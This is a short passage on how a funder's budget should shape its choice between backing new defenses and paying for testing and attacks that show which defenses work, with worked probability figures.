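How much of this risk a funder should take depends on its budget. With $1 million, a funder can make three grants for new defenses. If each defense has a 10% chance of surviving, there is a 73% chance that none will. The same money would buy about 40 verdicts. With $30 million, a funder can make 90 grants, and even if each defense has only a 2% chance, the odds are about five to one that at least one survives. A small funder should therefore favor testing, tools and people, while a large one can also afford to back unusual defenses, provided it pays for the attacks that will show which work.
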